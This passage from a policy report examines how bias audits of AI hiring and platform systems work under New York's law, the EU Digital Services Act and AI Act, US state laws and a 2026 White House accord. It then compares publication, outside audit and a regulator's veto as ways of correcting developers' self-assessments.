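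Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids drawing conclusions from very few people, but the groups left out are mostly Indigenous. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason. Auditors could instead combine several years of data for these groups.

The law lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues think audits of HireVue's software published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably include results from the same analyses. Pooling gives auditors larger samples, but, as with Pymetrics, software can pass based on an average over many jobs while treating a group badly in one of them. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits.

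Auditors may use test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of reports did. Some of these audits used a random number generator to produce scores for invented applicants. Such scores would differ between groups only by chance, regardless of how the software scored real people.

The law doesn't prevent much of this. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that it leaves auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. It also doesn't specify whether they should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list unreliable data and the limited range of groups among the law's problems. They work for an audit firm, Eticas, and might benefit from stricter requirements,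 but the law they criticise already brings auditors business.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mainly waited for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the department's first two years of enforcement. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

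The department also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though these weren't confirmed violations. The difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

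The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money and staff and a new data analysis division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The law could therefore work better than its first two years suggest, but enforcing it will still be hard while employers can avoid it by describing their hiring process differently.

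Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The law has at least made public some results that job seekers and researchers would not otherwise have seen, and it has given auditors a reason to develop their methods. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in the city. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters treat them.

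### The EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own "systemic risks" every year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act names discrimination, violations of privacy and gender-based violence among these risks. The companies must then reduce the risks they find and pay an outside auditor to check that they have complied.

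The Act bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result and limits their other work for the platform. But the platform still chooses its auditor, an arrangement the Gujarat experiment improved on.

Platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition that reviewed them in 2025, complained that they focused on content posted by users and paid too little attention to the platforms' own design. It also found little evidence of meaningful consultation and too little data to judge whether safeguards worked. The focus on user posts matters for minorities because a platform that counts hateful posts may still miss discrimination by its own software, such as a recommendation system that shows job adverts mostly to men, or a filter that wrongly removes posts in a minority dialect.

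The European Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and it has begun to challenge assessments:

- **TikTok Lite:** In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app that rewarded people for watching videos without first assessing the risks, particularly addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.
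- **Temu:** In July 2025, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Temu had assessed the risk of illegal products inadequately, because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace.
- **Grok:** In January 2026, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform, including sexualised images of real people.

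The TikTok case shows that a regulator can quickly stop a product whose developer never assessed it. Judging a poor assessment takes longer. None of these cases was about discrimination in the narrow sense, although fake sexual images demean the people they show, most of whom are women. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the company's misleading verification badges, its archive of adverts and researchers' access to data, not its risk assessment.

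The Act does little about hiring software or AI models sold directly to companies, because it covers AI only as part of a large platform or search engine.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does cover such software. Systems used to screen job applicants, assess loan applications or decide on welfare benefits count as high-risk. Their developers must look for risks to fundamental rights, check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document their tests. The Act also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. That could help with the missing data that undermines New York's audits.

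The EU AI Act requires developers to assess whether their high-risk systems comply, but for most of these systems, including hiring software, the developer certifies its own compliance. Only some systems, mainly those for biometric identification, may need approval from an outside body. A developer could therefore follow the procedure and still certify a system that harms a group the developer didn't consider.

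Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system, and send the results to a regulator. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, how humans will oversee it and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers that use AI to screen job applicants.

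A city that wanted to use software like Amsterdam's Smart Check would therefore have to do such an assessment, but a company that used software to reject thousands of job applicants would not. The evidence from Pymetrics makes that omission hard to justify, because much of the harm there depended on which job an employer used a model for.

Developers can exempt some systems from the high-risk rules if they conclude that the systems don't materially influence decisions. This discretion resembles the kind that weakens New York's law, but it is narrower because developers must document their reasoning and show it to regulators on request, and because a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Most hiring screeners probably profile people.

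Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document how they made and tested these models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious harm to fundamental rights. However, the code of practice that most leading developers use to show compliance names four risks they must always address: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They should consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide that these aren't systemic.

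The Act's duties take effect at different times:

| Duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Hiring, credit, welfare and other stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

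Negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed on the two postponements in May 2026, so the duties most relevant to discrimination have no results to judge yet.

### US state laws

American states have increasingly regulated AI, while the federal government has retreated from the idea that a neutral-looking test can be discriminatory. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Burrows argues that existing civil rights law is still one of the few ways to hold employers accountable for biased software.

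Some new state laws deal with discrimination and others require outside audits, but few do both. The table draws on Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) for the first two laws and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* for the rest.

| Law | Main requirement | Social harms |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell employees when they use it for employment decisions | Covers discrimination at work, but requires no audit |
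| Connecticut SB 5 | From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and employees what a tool is for and what data it uses | Covers discrimination at work, but requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced models must have an independent audit every year | Concentrates on catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state will develop standards for outside assessors and keep a register of AI auditors | Depends on the standards |
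| Virginia HB 797 | A commission will recommend how to license AI auditors | Not yet decided |

Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects could help applicants more than a duty to publish results, because an employer can't comply by reporting a low ratio and carrying on. The law also prohibits using postcodes as a proxy for characteristics such as race. But somebody still has to find the discrimination, and without an audit or a published result, rejected applicants will have little evidence of it. The state has postponed the detailed rules on how employers must notify people.

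Connecticut's law may reduce the fear that testing will create evidence for plaintiffs. Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so a developer or employer that tests carefully could benefit even if it finds a problem and fixes it. But an employer could also commission an easy test to use in court. California's civil rights rules have also treated such testing as relevant evidence since October 2025. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex requirements for employers there.

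In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required users to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law before it took effect, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower one that relies more on notices and drops the impact assessments.

California will allow only registered auditors to offer or conduct AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the measure. This could exclude unqualified firms. But if the state defines an audit broadly, the rule could also unintentionally discourage university researchers and journalists, who have found some of the clearest evidence of social harm without being official auditors.

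### The White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

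On 3 December, company leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, but the accord remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors will examine. A company could pick a firm whose expertise suits the standards it hopes to get.

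Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm helps to design a company's controls and then evaluates them. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. These objections are reasonable and match the evidence on audits in other industries. But Desai is chief executive of Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation.

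The accord will probably do little about social harms. Its commitments concern risks and safeguards in general terms, so a company could ask its auditor to check for demeaning portrayal or discrimination, for example by testing whether its model works equally well for Black and white users. But the December deadlines don't require such checks, and an administration that opposes disparate-impact rules is unlikely to insist on them.

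### Publication, audit or a regulator's veto

These laws can correct a developer's self-assessment by requiring the developer to publish it, requiring an outside audit of it, or letting a regulator test and block the product.

Publishing the results is the cheapest option and lets anyone look for mistakes. It works best when readers can understand the results and act on them. A company choosing between hiring tools could do both with a table of pass rates by group and job, but a job seeker usually can't, because refusing to be screened may mean giving up a chance at the job. Wright and colleagues found that none of the audit reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Companies may also withhold results, as some seem to have done in New York.

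An audit can catch false or careless claims that readers would miss. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives, but warns that tests that measure what assessors want are notoriously difficult to design. Legislators may respond by requiring something easy to calculate, as New York did with the impact ratio. Specifying the measure in law makes audits comparable, but it also lets developers tailor their systems to that measure.

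A regulator with the power to block a product can act even when the developer disagrees. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after giving users more information and control over their data. This was a quick response to a social harm, the loss of privacy, but biased hiring software is much less visible than ChatGPT, a famous product that the regulator could examine for itself.

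Under the AI Act, regulators will be able to demand a developer's documentation, have a high-risk system tested and order its withdrawal. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, will be able to request a test if the documentation isn't enough to determine whether a system discriminates. This power could correct a self-assessment more directly than any of the American laws described here, if those bodies have the staff to use it and are willing to do so.

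Blocking products can also do harm. Suppose 10 of 100 hiring tools discriminate, and a regulator's test catches eight of them but also fails nine of the 90 fair ones. Nine of the 17 tools it blocks would then be fair. If employers went back to biased recruiters, some applicants would be worse off. A regulator could limit this harm by ordering a second test, or by restricting a tool only in the jobs where it had found a gap between groups of applicants.

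The power to block also depends on the government that holds it, whose priorities can change. The EEOC once encouraged employers to look for disparate impact and is now trying to withdraw that guidance. Published results are harder to withdraw, and private plaintiffs can use them when a regulator stops pursuing the issue.

None of the three would catch every harm before release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommend that governments also collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use to find gaps in existing rules. Chatbot users could supply many of these reports, but job applicants can't see hiring software's selection rates, so regulators would probably have to collect those themselves.

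For unfair allocation, the most promising arrangement would combine parts of all three. Employers would declare which tools they use and file results for each job. A regulator would re-check a random sample and could restrict a tool that failed. No law described here does all of this for discrimination, so the best evidence that it would work still comes from the Gujarat experiment.
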